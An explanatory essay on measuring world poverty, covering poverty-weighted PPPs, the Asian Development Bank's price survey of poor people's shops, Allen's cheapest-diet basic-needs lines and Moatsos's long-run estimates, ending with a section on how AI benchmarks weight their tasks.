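Reddy and Pogge's example of food and haircuts compared India with the United States, the kind of pair for which weights matter most. A global count of the poor does not need that comparison, because Nepal's poverty line can be converted into Indian rupees without going through dollars. Using all 50 national lines and three different index formulas, Deaton and Dupriez got global lines between 485 and 495 rupees a month, a range of 2%. When they expressed the same lines in dollars for readers, the results ran from $0.92 to $1.19 a day. The number of poor people was almost the same in all three cases, so nearly all the uncertainty was in the dollar figure.

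### Fifty poverty lines or fifteen

The choice of national poverty lines changed the count far more than the choice of weights did.

| National lines behind the global line | PPPs | Poor people in 2005, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 very poor countries (World Bank) | Ordinary, from the ICP | 1,319 |
| 14 of the same 15 countries | Poverty-weighted | 1,129 to 1,209 |
| 50 countries, counted by their number of poor people | Poverty-weighted | 865 to 874 |

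The ranges come from three index formulas. Deaton and Dupriez attribute most of the drop between the top two rows to housing rather than to the new weights. Several of the very poor countries had faulty ICP figures for housing, because their national accounts made little or no allowance for the rental value of owned homes. Excluding those figures raised these countries' PPPs, which made their national lines worth less in international currency and lowered the global line.

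The further drop of about 300 million comes mainly from India, whose low national poverty line is missing from the group of 15 but has a large weight in the group of 50.

In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Price indexes, inequality, and the measurement of world poverty*, Deaton (2010) used this to explain a sudden worsening of the official poverty figures. World Bank economists had counted 1,377 million poor people in 2005 using the 2005 PPPs and the poverty line based on 15 countries. Their older methods would have given 931 million. Deaton attributed almost all of the difference to the new line and thought the new PPPs had little effect on the count.

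The PPPs from that round had problems too. *Assessing the Impact of the 2017 PPPs on the International Poverty Line* (Jolliffe, Mahler and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which Deaton and Bettina Aten concluded that the 2005 round overstated prices in most developing countries. The ICP had linked its regions through a small set of "ring" countries, a method it has since abandoned. Jolliffe and colleagues attribute the extra half a billion poor people to a mixture of real changes and changes of method. An overstatement common to all poor countries would mostly cancel out once the Bank reset the line, so Deaton's explanation could still be at least partly right.

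Some later revisions have been smaller. When the Bank moved from 2011 to 2017 PPPs and from $1.90 to $2.15 a day, the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2017 fell by only 15 million. The estimate fell by 34 million in sub-Saharan Africa and rose slightly everywhere else. Jolliffe and colleagues found that the $2.15 line was robust to changes in the countries and national poverty lines used to set it.

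### Prices that new weights cannot correct

All of these calculations use the ICP's national average prices. Deaton and Dupriez say plainly that they made no attempt to find out what poor people pay. To see what this leaves out, let *s* be poor people's own price relatives, while *r* remains the official ones. For each item, the gap between the index that poor people actually face and the official index has two parts:

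gap = (v − w) × r + v × (s − r)

The left-hand part, summed over all items, gives the effect of new weights, as before. The right-hand part is the effect of new prices, which reweighting cannot capture because the official data contain only *r*.

The same thing can happen with inflation. In the invented country with one rich and one poor household, the poor household's costs rose by 70% when food doubled in price. If food doubled only on average, and the cheap rice and lentils that the poor household eats rose by 120%, its costs would rise by 0.7 × 120% = 84%. An index with the poor household's own weights would still give 70%, which is 14 points too low, because it uses the average price rise for food. Martin's estimate for the United States also leaves out these differences within categories.

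Measuring the missing part requires collecting prices in shops. The Asian Development Bank's *Research Study on Poverty-Specific Purchasing Power Parities* (2008) describes an attempt to do this in 16 economies alongside the ICP's 2005 round. Workshop participants listed 155 products that poor people typically buy, compared with 656 on the ICP's regional list for household consumption. Between August and November 2006, price collectors visited the shops and markets that poor people use and priced products in the quantities that poor people buy, such as one kilogram of rice instead of the ICP's ten. Staff then used national inflation figures to adjust the prices back to mid-2005.

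Most prices were lower than the ICP's, even after an adjustment for quantity. The share of matched products that cost less ranged from 75% in Nepal to 95% in Viet Nam. The difference was greatest for non-food items. A men's T-shirt cost between 21% and 63% of the ICP's price, depending on the country, and a street-side haircut in Bangladesh cost 18%. But in Fiji, more than half of the matched foods cost the same or more in the shops that poor people use. The Asian Development Bank suggests that savings on food are smaller because people who buy small amounts as they need them cannot wait for a low price, and because transport raises food prices in remote areas.

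The T-shirts were probably of lower quality. Kerosene, which varies much less in quality, cost between 11% less and 42% more than in the ICP's survey. So the figures are weak evidence that the poor pay less for the same things. But the difference in quality is not a serious problem for a PPP, because it compares a cheap T-shirt in India with a cheap T-shirt in Malaysia.

Lower prices for the poor do not necessarily mean a lower PPP either. The Asian Development Bank illustrates this with eggs. If an egg costs 2.00 rupees in India and 0.28 ringgit in Malaysia, the PPP for eggs is 7.14 rupees to the ringgit. If poor people pay 1.90 rupees and 0.24 ringgit, eggs are cheaper for them in both countries, but the PPP rises to 7.92. A discount for the poor affects the PPP only if it is proportionally larger in one country than in the other.

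### New weights against new prices in Asia

The Asian Development Bank calculated PPPs in two stages, one for each part of the gap. It first combined the ICP's prices with the budget shares of households near the poverty line, and then replaced the prices as well. The table gives the results for seven countries, measured against the Malaysian ringgit.

| | Change from new weights | Further change from new prices | Total change in the PPP |
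|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | −0.9% | −14.9% | −15.7% |
| India | +0.8% | −13.4% | −12.7% |
| Indonesia | +0.9% | −20.4% | −19.6% |
| Philippines | −2.6% | +12.2% | +9.3% |
| Lao PDR | +5.9% | +1.7% | +7.7% |
| Fiji | −10.1% | +2.0% | −8.3% |
| Maldives | −8.8% | +10.0% | +0.3% |

Across the 15 currencies other than the ringgit, new weights changed the PPP by an average of 3.5% and new prices by 8.7%, ignoring the direction of the change. On this evidence, well over half of the error in a poor household's PPP comes from the prices inside the categories. In Bangladesh, India and Indonesia, nearly all of it does, so reweighting the ICP's data alone would have made the ordinary PPPs for those countries look accurate. In the Maldives, two large corrections happened to cancel each other out.

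Even the 3.5% probably overstates the effect of poor people's weights. The Asian Development Bank measured the change from the official PPPs, so the figure also includes any disagreement between surveys and national accounts and any difference in method. Fiji, the Maldives and Lao PDR had three of the largest changes. Deaton and Dupriez recalculated price levels without using the spending of the poor. They took whole-nation weights from the national accounts, left out rent and applied a single formula to all countries. The three countries still moved in the same directions relative to Malaysia, by about −10%, −16% and +11%.

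The estimated effect of new prices also has weaknesses. The price survey for the poor covered only 45 basic headings, against the ICP's 110, so some of the change may come from the shorter list. The survey also relied on experts' views of what poor people buy and where. Deaton and Dupriez would prefer to take prices from household surveys, for example by dividing what a family spent on rice by the amount it bought. These figures reflect actual purchases, but they don't separate price from quality. The Asian Development Bank compared them with prices from its own survey of shops in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Nepal. The shop prices were slightly higher but fairly close, so it is unlikely that the experts were badly wrong about what food costs the poor.

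Using the new prices also changed the estimated poverty rates. With a line of $1.46 a day, the old dollar-a-day standard adjusted for American inflation, the rate fell from 41% to 23% in Indonesia, from 59% to 50% in India and from 67% to 55% in Bangladesh, but rose from 29% to 34% in the Philippines. These comparisons hold the line fixed in ringgit. When the Asian Development Bank derived a regional line from the 16 countries' own poverty lines, the new prices raised that line by about 4%, from 2.83 to 2.95 ringgit, which offset some of the fall in poverty rates. Most countries still had lower rates with the new prices than with new weights alone.

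Its staff suspected that India's PPP was lower partly because the survey of poor people's shops included prices for subsidised rice and wheat. Changing the weight on cereals would not have added those prices to the data.

### The African test

World Bank staff repeated the reweighting for 28 African countries with prices from the ICP's 2011 round (Dikhanov, Hamadeh and colleagues, 2017, *Poverty-specific purchasing power parities in Africa*). They again found that poverty-weighted PPPs were very similar to ordinary ones. This matters because the ICP had changed its methods after 2005, so the earlier result could have been peculiar to one round.

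They also tested Pogge and Reddy's objection more directly, by removing the items they judged irrelevant to the poor, and found that the overall effect was negligible. One possible reason follows from the ceiling on reweighting. If items such as cars and plane tickets take 5% of a nation's spending and all the price relatives lie within 0.4 of one another, removing those items cannot change the index by more than 0.02.

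Neither test in Africa used prices from the places where poor people shop, so the Asian result remains unchallenged there. The World Bank's *Poverty PPPs*, a summary of this research, acknowledges that using one set of prices assumes the poor pay what everyone else pays. It adds that a full study would probably require a separate price collection alongside the ICP.

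## What does Allen's standard basket of basic needs change?

Deaton and Dupriez kept the ICP's list of goods and changed how much each one counts, whereas Allen replaced the list. His basic needs poverty line is the lowest local cost of meeting fixed requirements for food, fuel, light, clothing, soap and housing. The goods that meet those requirements can differ completely between countries. In the developing countries he studied, this line averaged about 40% more than $1.90 a day, the World Bank's line when he published in 2017. It raised the count of poor people by half, mainly because it sets a more demanding standard rather than because it corrects an error in PPPs.

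### From fixed goods to fixed requirements

Allen first used baskets to study wages in past centuries. He drew up a bare subsistence basket and a more comfortable "respectability" basket, each a list of goods in fixed quantities, and divided workers' wages by the cost of each basket. The result is called a welfare ratio. A ratio of 2 means wages could buy the basket twice. In *Global poverty and 'when necessity replaces desire'*, David Warsh quotes Allen's suggestion that the World Bank follow historians and adopt an explicit definition of poverty.

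A fixed list is open to Ravallion's objection that people in different countries eat different things. The economist Branko Milanovic describes the trade-off in *Bob Allen's new "poverty machine" and its implications* (2018): the more alike the baskets are, the less they resemble what people in some regions eat.

National poverty lines have the opposite problem, since their baskets suit their countries but represent different standards of living. In a 2016 draft of his paper, Allen traced the food baskets behind several of these lines. Kenya's had only maize and beans and supplied 1,715 calories a day, while Egypt's supplied 2,114 and included meat, eggs and cheese. The baskets' order from cheapest to most expensive changed when Allen priced them in Indian rupees instead of American dollars.

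Allen's solution keeps the requirements the same and lets the foods vary, as Reddy and Pogge had proposed. He added the rule that the foods must be the cheapest combination that meets the requirements.

### The cheapest diet in two countries

Finding that combination is a problem in linear programming, a method for minimising or maximising a sum subject to limits. If *p* is the price of each food and *F* the amount of it in the diet, the aim is to make

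cost = p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + … + pₙFₙ

as small as possible. Each nutrient adds a condition. If a kilogram of each food contains *c* units of the nutrient and a person needs *R* units, then

c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + … + cₙFₙ ≥ R

No amount can be negative, but most can be zero.

Suppose a person needs 2,100 calories and 50 grams of protein a day, and that two countries with the same currency sell three foods.

| | Calories per kg | Protein per kg | Price in A | Price in B |
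|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 3,600 | 80 g | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Rice | 3,600 | 70 g | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Beans | 3,400 | 220 g | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In country A, maize is the cheapest source of calories. A diet of 583 grams of maize supplies all 2,100 calories but only 47 grams of protein. Beans have more protein, so the cheapest diet combines 562 grams of maize with 23 grams of beans and costs 0.243. In country B, rice is cheaper than maize but has less protein, so the cheapest diet needs more beans. It combines 527 grams of rice with 60 grams of beans and costs 0.285.

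Meeting the same needs therefore costs 17% more in B. A fixed basket would overstate the cost in one of the two places. A's maize and beans would cost 0.412 in B, 44% more than people there need to spend, and B's rice and beans would cost 0.522 in A, more than twice what people there need.

Using the budgets of the poor as weights does not solve this. Suppose that poor people in both countries eat exactly these diets. A's basket costs 69% more in B than in A, and B's basket costs 45% less. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(1.69 × 0.55) = 0.96, so B appears 4% cheaper when it is 17% more expensive. The example is extreme because nobody in either country eats the other's staple. The index is more accurate where people eat some of both.

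The number of foods in a solution cannot exceed the number of requirements, which is why two foods were enough here. Adding or tightening a requirement can never make the diet cheaper. A small price change can alter the choice of foods while barely affecting the total cost. In Allen's 2016 draft, raising the price of maize flour in China by 1% brought 121 kilograms of rice a year into the diet and hardly changed its cost.

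### Four diets

The economist George Stigler posed this problem in 1945 using American prices. His solution for 1939 was a yearly supply of wheat flour, dried beans, cabbage, spinach and evaporated milk. Stigler did not recommend it to anyone. Allen agrees that people in rich countries do not eat this way, but thinks such diets come close to what people eat when their main problem is survival.

The researcher then has to choose the requirements. Allen calculated four diets for 20 countries, from Niger to the United States, mostly using 2011 ICP prices.

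| Diet | Requirements per person | Average number of foods | Average weight per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 calories | 1,700 calories a day | 1 | 131 kg |
| Calories, protein and fat | 2,100 calories, 50 g of protein, 34 g of fat | 2.4 | 200 kg |
| Basic | The same, plus iron, folate, thiamine, niacin, vitamin C and vitamin B12 | 5 | 344 kg |
| Full course | The same, plus six more vitamins and minerals | 6.4 | 426 kg |

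The amounts of vitamins and minerals are the recommended daily allowances for India, averaged over the ages and sexes of the Indian population.

Allen rejected the 1,700-calorie diet because in eight countries it consists only of vegetable oil, about a cup a day, which nobody could live on. The diet with protein and fat is more plausible but contains almost no vitamin C and no B12, so people who followed it would risk scurvy and anaemia. The full-course diet requires implausible amounts of food, including 763 kilograms a year in China. That left the basic diet, which usually combines a grain with some oil, a cheap vegetable or cassava for vitamin C, and a little milk or fish for B12.

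### Rent, fuel and cloth

Allen budgets the other needs separately, allowing each person three square metres of housing, about as much as in the slums of Nairobi. In most of the poor countries, rent was $0.50 to $1.00 per square metre a month at market exchange rates, compared with roughly $25 in the United States, Britain and France. Three square metres of a cheap New York apartment cost $1.76 a day, so a person with $1.90 a day would have 14 cents left for everything else.

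The needs for fuel, light and clothing depend on climate. Allen based his estimates of them on two surveys of industrial workers, one from Bombay in 1921–22 and one from St Petersburg in 1907–08. Low-paid workers in Bombay bought clothes, shoes and bedding worth about 19 metres of cotton cloth per person, and those in St Petersburg bought about 53 metres' worth. He interpolated between these figures for other cities using heating degree-days, which measure how far and for how long the outdoor temperature stays below a comfortable indoor temperature. A city with half as many degree-days as St Petersburg would get about 36 metres.

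Allen used physics to calculate heating needs, assuming that four people share a room of 12 square metres and keep it at 15°C. That takes about 12 million British thermal units of fuel per person a year in St Petersburg and none in Bombay, where people need only 1.6 million for cooking.

These allowances make a large difference in cold countries. Using one fixed basket for every country, Allen had found that Russian wages were about twice the cost of subsistence during most of the nineteenth century. According to Milanovic, a basket suited to the climate lowers that ratio to about 1.

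### More poor people, mostly in Asia

The basic needs line averages $2.63 a day in developing countries and $3.96 in the richer OECD countries, according to the American Economic Association's *Reconsidering the poverty line* (2017). Both figures are in 2011 PPP dollars, so they are not directly comparable with the World Bank's current line of $3.00, which is in 2021 dollars. Each country has its own basic needs line. *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China* (Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel, 2023) cites Allen's figures of $1.74 for Zimbabwe, $3.19 for Egypt and $4.02 for France.

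In the 17 countries for which Allen could make the comparison, 50% more people were poor under his poverty lines than under the Bank's. The results for sub-Saharan Africa barely changed. The number of poor people rose by 20% in India and 74% in China, and roughly tripled in Indonesia, Vietnam and Sri Lanka. Indonesia's poverty rate went from 14% to 46%.

The Indonesian figure is fragile. In the 2016 draft, Indonesia's line with the basic diet was only $1.70, which is below the Bank's line and would have lowered the poverty rate. That diet relied on maize and wheat flour, whereas the 2017 diet is based on rice. The draft also included only three metres of cloth a year. Indonesia is tropical, so heating cannot explain the change. The new diet and the larger non-food budget probably account for most of it.

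Allen also found extreme poverty in rich countries. In the United States, it affected 1.5% of the population, or 4.6 million people. He used rents from big cities, but even with rent close to zero, the American figure was 3.6 million.

### Why a higher count does not mean that PPPs are too low

When Allen converted his poverty lines into PPPs against the US dollar, those for developing and middle-income countries were only about half to three-quarters of the ordinary ones. By this measure, ordinary PPPs overstate the cost of basic needs in poor countries relative to the United States, whereas Pogge and Reddy charge that they understate poor people's costs. Milanovic still sees Allen's results as vindicating the two critics, at least in showing that no single line can serve the whole world.

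The arithmetic explains why. A PPP for basic needs is a country's line in its own currency divided by the American line. Dividing that by the ordinary PPP gives

basic-needs PPP ÷ ordinary PPP = country's line in ordinary PPP dollars ÷ American line

Allen's American line is $3.72, so the average developing country has a ratio of 2.63/3.72, or about 0.7. The ratio is low because the American line is high, and nearly half of that line is rent. Allen's rounded budget shares allow a rough breakdown.

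| Dollars a day at ordinary PPPs | Developing countries | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1.75 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| Everything except rent | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Whole line | 2.63 | 3.72 | 0.7 |

For food alone, the ordinary PPPs understate poor countries' costs by almost half, much as Pogge and Reddy argued. The gap narrows when fuel and clothing are added, and once rent is included, the ordinary PPPs overstate those costs.

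The 2016 draft confirms this. It gave every country the same tropical budget for cloth and fuel and set housing at 5% of the other costs. In that draft, the American line was only $1.11, and PPPs for the basic diet in developing countries averaged 1.9 times ordinary PPPs. Between the two versions, the American line more than tripled, while the average line for developing countries rose by less than a quarter.

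The number of poor people in Indonesia depends on Indonesian incomes and the Indonesian poverty line, not on New York rents. Allen counts more poor people because his lines for developing countries average $2.63 instead of $1.90, and a higher line gives a higher count whichever PPPs one uses.

The differences between poor countries are better evidence against the ordinary PPPs. Once Allen had added the non-food items, one of the diets in the draft cost exactly $1.90 on average in developing countries. The same requirements cost $1.27 in Gambia and $2.51 in Sri Lanka. A uniform line of $1.90 would count some Gambians as poor who could meet these needs and miss many Sri Lankans who could not. The Bank cannot remove this kind of error by resetting its line.

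Some of that spread probably comes from inaccurate prices. Deaton and Dupriez averaged about a hundred headings, so one mistake had little effect on their PPPs. Allen's diets depend on a handful of prices, and because the method minimizes cost, it tends to select foods whose recorded prices are too low. It included mackerel in the diet for landlocked Zimbabwe until Allen removed it by hand. Prices that are too high can also distort the diet. In the draft, the cheapest diet for India used maize because the ICP priced wheat flour at 27.54 rupees a kilogram. With the price of 18.86 rupees from an Indian survey of rural shops, the diet shifted to wheat, which many of India's poor eat.

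### Do poor people eat the cheapest diet?

Allen's case for linear programming depends partly on whether the method describes real behaviour. So he compared the basic diet with average food supplies in 1961, which is the earliest year in the United Nations data and a time when many people in developing countries were certainly poor.

| Kilograms per person a year | Developing countries, predicted | Developing countries, 1961 | Rich countries, predicted | Rich countries, 1961 |
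|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain and bread | 170 | 138 | 203 | 109 |
| Fats and oils | 5 | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| Animal products and fish | 28 | 41 | 48 | 358 |
| Vegetables, nuts and fruit | 90 | 132 | 51 | 259 |
| Other, such as sugar and alcohol | 0 | 19 | 0 | 164 |
| Total | 293 | 334 | 314 | 906 |

The match is much closer for the developing countries, though the method still predicts too much grain and too few vegetables. It identifies the main grain correctly in 11 of the 14. The misses include China and India, where it chooses sorghum and millet but even the poor also ate a good deal of rice and wheat.

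This is a fairly weak test. It compares a diet based on 2011 prices with what whole populations ate fifty years earlier. Allen had also picked the basic diet from the four partly because it fitted these figures best, so they can't independently confirm his choice. Francisco Ferreira, a World Bank economist, raises the mismatch in dates in *Global poverty today, the 1908 winter in St. Petersburg, and 'controversy bias'*, citing Martin Ravallion, who thought Allen could have used data from around 2011.

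Ravallion's main objection, in a comment on the paper quoted by the American Economic Association, was that a nutritious diet of foods people rarely eat may be just as unacceptable in the poorest country as in the richest. He called the method a "step backwards". Allen replied that people in extreme poverty do change what they eat in order to survive, and that if his diets were unacceptably frugal, his poverty lines should be lower than the Bank's, yet nearly all of them are higher. That reply is only partly convincing, since a diet can be expensive because it meets a long list of vitamin requirements and still consist of foods nobody wants.

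The economist David Atkin studied people who had moved within India and kept buying the foods they grew up with. Allen infers from this work that habit raises the cost of calories by about 5% even for deprived groups, which would add about 3% to the poverty line. Availability may matter more than habit. In 2011 the cheapest diet in Bangladesh used wheat, but wheat was scarce in the countryside, and a diet based on rice cost 14% more.

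Even if Indians prefer rice to millet, Allen sees no reason to give them a more expensive poverty line, since people in Niger live on millet and sorghum. In his view, the line covers needs, not satisfaction. Its nutrient allowances also exceed what people need to avoid acute deficiency, so a family can give up some vitamins to buy sugar or a favourite spice.

### Thiamine, niacin and the missing diet

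The choice of nutrients is a more serious weakness, because it largely determines how many people count as poor. When the diet has to meet requirements only for calories, protein and fat, Allen's average poverty line for developing countries is $1.84, almost the same as the World Bank's. His higher count of poor people therefore depends on the six extra vitamins and minerals. In the invented example, raising the protein requirement from 50 to 60 grams a day would increase the cost of the diet by 12% in country A and 9% in country B, with no change in prices.

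Medicine has no exact cut-off for adequate nutrition. Pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin, appears in populations where men get less than 7 milligrams of niacin a day, but the World Health Organization recommends 21. About 90% of Indians are anaemic by current standards, so a poverty line that includes enough iron to prevent anaemia does not separate the poor from everyone else.

Allen knew this and had once used a lower standard. Ferreira points out that the 2016 draft had a fifth diet, called "reduced basic", which halved the allowances for iron, folate, thiamine and niacin. With non-food items included, this diet cost exactly $1.90 a day, and Allen presented it at the time as a new foundation for the Bank's line. He left it out of the published paper and concluded that the Bank's line is too low. Ferreira suspects that disagreement with the Bank made the paper easier to publish,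 but that is speculation. Not all of Allen's revisions raised the line, since he also cut the fat requirement from 55 grams to 34.

Ferreira also questions the rents, which for most countries come from poor districts of large cities, although most extremely poor people live in the countryside. Allen answers this well for developing countries: when he halved the urban rents there, the poverty lines hardly changed, because rent is only 5% to 10% of the total. In rich countries rent is about half, and Allen accepts that those lines apply only to big cities.

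The climate adjustment is harder to defend. Ferreira asks whether surveys of cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire and coal miners in Mongolia would have given the same result as the surveys of mill hands in Bombay and factory workers in St Petersburg. A discrepancy between Allen's draft and published paper adds to the doubt. For St Petersburg workers in 1907–08, the draft cites budgets that show fuel use of slightly under 2 million thermal units per person, while the published paper puts the average at almost 25 million. The heating calculation supports a figure well above the draft's, and few of the world's poor live in such cold places, so the effect on the global count is probably small.

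### Who should decide what poverty means?

Ferreira prefers the Bank's method because it lets the poorest countries define poverty, and he thinks they know best what it means for them. Allen disputes that the poverty lines really come from those countries. He says social scientists drew up most of them, often Westerners and in many cases World Bank employees, and that only India's came from a local political process. Both methods therefore rely on experts' judgement. Allen's method makes those judgements easier to see, which is how Ferreira found the missing diet.

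Allen and Ferreira were members of the commission led by Anthony Atkinson, which had considered both approaches. The commission advised the Bank to keep the $1.90 line, convert it into local currencies once and then adjust it only for local inflation. Allen gives two reasons for this advice. The Bank had asked the commission how to monitor progress up to 2030 from its existing estimates, not how to redefine poverty. The line had also gained political status as the measure of an agreed goal, and changing it midway would have confused the record. The second reason is much weaker now because the Bank has since replaced the line twice.

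The commission recommended the basic-needs approach as an alternative or complementary measure, according to *Global extreme poverty*, a 2021 chapter for the OECD by the economic historian Michail Moatsos.

### Two centuries of basic needs

Moatsos extended Allen's method to almost every country from 1820 to 2018. He estimates that 76% of the world's population lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and 10% in 2018. The number of people in extreme poverty was about 760 million in both years, but it peaked at 2 billion in 1995.

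The prices come from a survey that the International Labour Organization carried out each October from 1924 to 2008, asking governments what working families paid for basic foods. The survey covered too few products for the basic diet, so Moatsos took three steps:

1. Find the cheapest diet with enough calories, protein and fat in each country and year.
2. Multiply its cost by a factor from Allen's 2011 results to approximate the basic diet.
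3. Multiply again to add housing, fuel and clothing, with a factor that depends on the country's income.

The last two steps assume that the relationships Allen found in 2011 also held in, say, 1950, and any errors in his data carry over into the results. Moatsos left France out when estimating the factors because Allen's price for French flour was less than half a euro per kilogram, while the October survey implied about €1.50.

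For years before 1924 and after 2008, Moatsos had to adjust food costs with general consumer price indexes, so the series does not really follow the price of basic needs in those years. Food may have become more expensive relative to other goods after 2008. If it did, the estimate of 10% for 2018 is too low.

### China's missing prices

The method produces its strangest results in China, where the state fixed most prices until the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. The cheapest-diet calculation is based on the assumption that people can buy as much as they want at the listed price. In the invented example, people in country B can't buy rice at 0.45 if the shops have none.

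Moatsos estimated extreme poverty in China in 1990 under two sets of assumptions. Almost nobody was extremely poor if official prices were taken at face value, but almost everybody was if non-food prices were held at their 1995 level. He thought both results unrealistic and used their average, while warning that this was far from a solution.

Sullivan and colleagues, including Moatsos, later argued for using the official prices. With these, they estimate that extreme poverty in China averaged 5.6% from 1981 to 1990 (the World Bank estimates 88% for 1981 and 66% for 1990), then rose to 68% in 1995, after the government had freed prices. The cost of basic needs rose from $0.35 a day in 1990 to $2.70 in 1995, in 2011 PPP dollars, and incomes did not keep up.

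They answer the earlier doubts with evidence on prices and health. The state held down the prices of cloth and coal as well as food, and most urban families spent only 1% to 3% of their income on rent. Health data are also more consistent with low poverty than with the Bank's figures. In 1981, 45 of every 1,000 Chinese babies died in infancy, compared with 112 in India, although the Bank's line showed more poverty in China.

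This is good evidence that the Bank's figures misrank China and India in 1981, but weaker evidence for a rate as low as 5.6%. Public health care, which is not in Allen's basket, could have kept babies alive in families short of food. China's food supply in 1981 was only 103% of what the population needed, which left almost no room for waste or uneven distribution. The comparison of health data also stops in 1990, so it cannot confirm the jump to 68%.

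The treatment of China changes estimates of global poverty over time. In Moatsos's earlier series, the global rate in 1990 was between 30% and 40%. Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan, in an article for the LSE (2024), use China's official prices and get 21.2% for that year. They put the rate at about 17% in 2011, less than 6 percentage points below 1980, and the number of poor people at 1.20 billion, up from 1.01 billion. The world narrowly missed its goal of halving extreme poverty between 1990 and 2015 on these figures, but met it on Moatsos's earlier estimates. The 2011 figure comes from Allen's data, which use different prices, so part of the change since 2008 may be due to the switch.

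### The argument since the $3.00 line

The World Bank's new line of $3.00 a day is still disputed. In *Has extreme poverty really plunged since the 1980s?* (August 2025), Hickel, Sullivan and Moatsos argued that having more than this doesn't guarantee that a person can afford food, shelter, clothing and fuel in a particular place. The reprint in Naked Capitalism (2025) acknowledges that the solid price and survey data behind their alternative run only from 1980 to 2011, so their evidence bears more on the Bank's method than on its recent counts. In November 2025, an article in The India Forum cited Allen and Moatsos to argue similarly that the international line does not represent the same standard of living across countries or over time.

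Moatsos (2022), in *Long-Run Trends and Confidence Intervals in the Cost of Basic Needs*, applied the approach to less frugal standards, arguing that bare survival is too low a threshold for the twenty-first century. Our World in Data (2026) still publishes his estimates, which go back to 1820, alongside figures based on the $1.90 line.

For simplicity, both methods treat household members alike. The World Bank divides each household's consumption equally among them, and Allen gives everyone the same average requirement, though a labourer needs more food than a small child. In *How many children, men, and women are living in poverty globally?*, World Bank researchers (Tetteh-Baah, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2026) estimate poverty for individuals without assuming that they have identical needs or equal shares of household consumption.

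## Which tasks do AI benchmarks count, and how heavily?

Price indexes take their weights from household surveys, but few designers of AI benchmarks have anything similar. A benchmark's weights depend mostly on which tasks the designers could collect and score, and on how they average the results.

### How a task gets onto the list

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) find that most public benchmarks test coding, mathematics and factual recall, while tasks such as adjusting the tone of an email are rare. Programming and mathematics are common partly because they are easy to mark. A computer can check within seconds whether code passes its tests, but judging a legal memo or a slide deck takes an expert. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts compared pieces of work side by side,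 and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Developers' plans also affect which tasks benchmarks count. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) describe benchmarks as a main driver of the development of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, for example by operating a web browser. Developers use benchmarks to decide what to train agents on as well as how to test them, so a company that wants to sell a coding assistant has a reason to build coding benchmarks. Miller and Tang suspect a feedback loop in which programmers send AI models many prompts, coding therefore makes up a large share of the usage records, and designers then write more coding tests.

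Benchmark designers can also drop a task because models have become good at it. Once most models score above 90%, a test no longer helps anyone choose between them. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions and the dominant general benchmark through 2023. Leading models then passed 90%, and designers moved on to harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of questions that every model tested before its release had failed. People still ask the easier questions every day, so dropping them is like removing bread from a price index because its price has stopped changing.

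### Every question equal, or every category equal

The simplest rule counts every task equally. GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make existing software run faster, has 102 tasks. An agent passes a task if its changes are correct and make the program at least as fast as the reference solution. Each pass adds about 0.98 points to a score out of 100. Nobody has to choose weights, but a subject with more tasks counts for more, as programming did in the earlier example.

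The alternative is to give each category a fixed share. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this in its Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of nine tests. The weights below come from the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1. The last column shows each test's weight divided by its number of questions.

| Category (25% each) | Test | Questions or tasks | Weight | Weight per question |
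|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 15% | 0.16% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (work across business apps) | 657 | 5% | 0.008% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Coding | FrontierCode (changes to real software) | 132 | 15% | 0.11% |
| | Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 66 | 10% | 0.15% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 15% | 0.21% |
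| | CritPt, hard subset (research-level physics) | 40 | 10% | 0.25% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts, and not inventing them) | 3,000 | 15% | 0.005% |
| | HLE-Diamond (hard knowledge and reasoning) | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

One physics question in CritPt counts as much as 50 questions in AA-Omniscience. If every question in the index counted equally, the general category would have 78% of the weight instead of 25%, and science would have 2%.

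The choice of weights can make a large difference to a single model's total. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, with a total of 26.0. Weighting the four scores by the number of questions in each category would give about 32.

The effect of weighting categories equally also depends on where someone draws the boundaries between them. Suppose Artificial Analysis merged coding and science into one category and gave each of the resulting three categories a third of the weight. Coding and science would then together count for 33% instead of 50%, and Mistral Large 4 would score about 29.

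The scale of each test has a similar effect to its weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which, as in chess, depends on how often a model beats others in head-to-head comparisons. To turn the rating into a score between 0 and 1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points therefore becomes a lead of 10 percentage points on the test and 1.5 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 3 points on the index, the same effect as doubling the test's weight.

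### Counting only what separates the best models

Weights by difficulty give hard tests more influence. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, uses a close relative of this rule to combine 452 public benchmarks. The weight of each benchmark is a product of three factors:

weight = spread × reporting × recency

Spread measures how much the scores of the ten best recent models differ. Reporting is the share of recent models with a published score on the benchmark, and recency is higher if the newest models have a published score. Hudson scales each factor so that the benchmark ranking highest on it gets 1. A benchmark with a spread of 0.9, reporting of 0.2 and recency of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, so it hardly counts even though it separates the best models very well.

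Unlike pure difficulty weighting, this rule also gives no weight to a test that all the leading models fail, because their scores have no spread.

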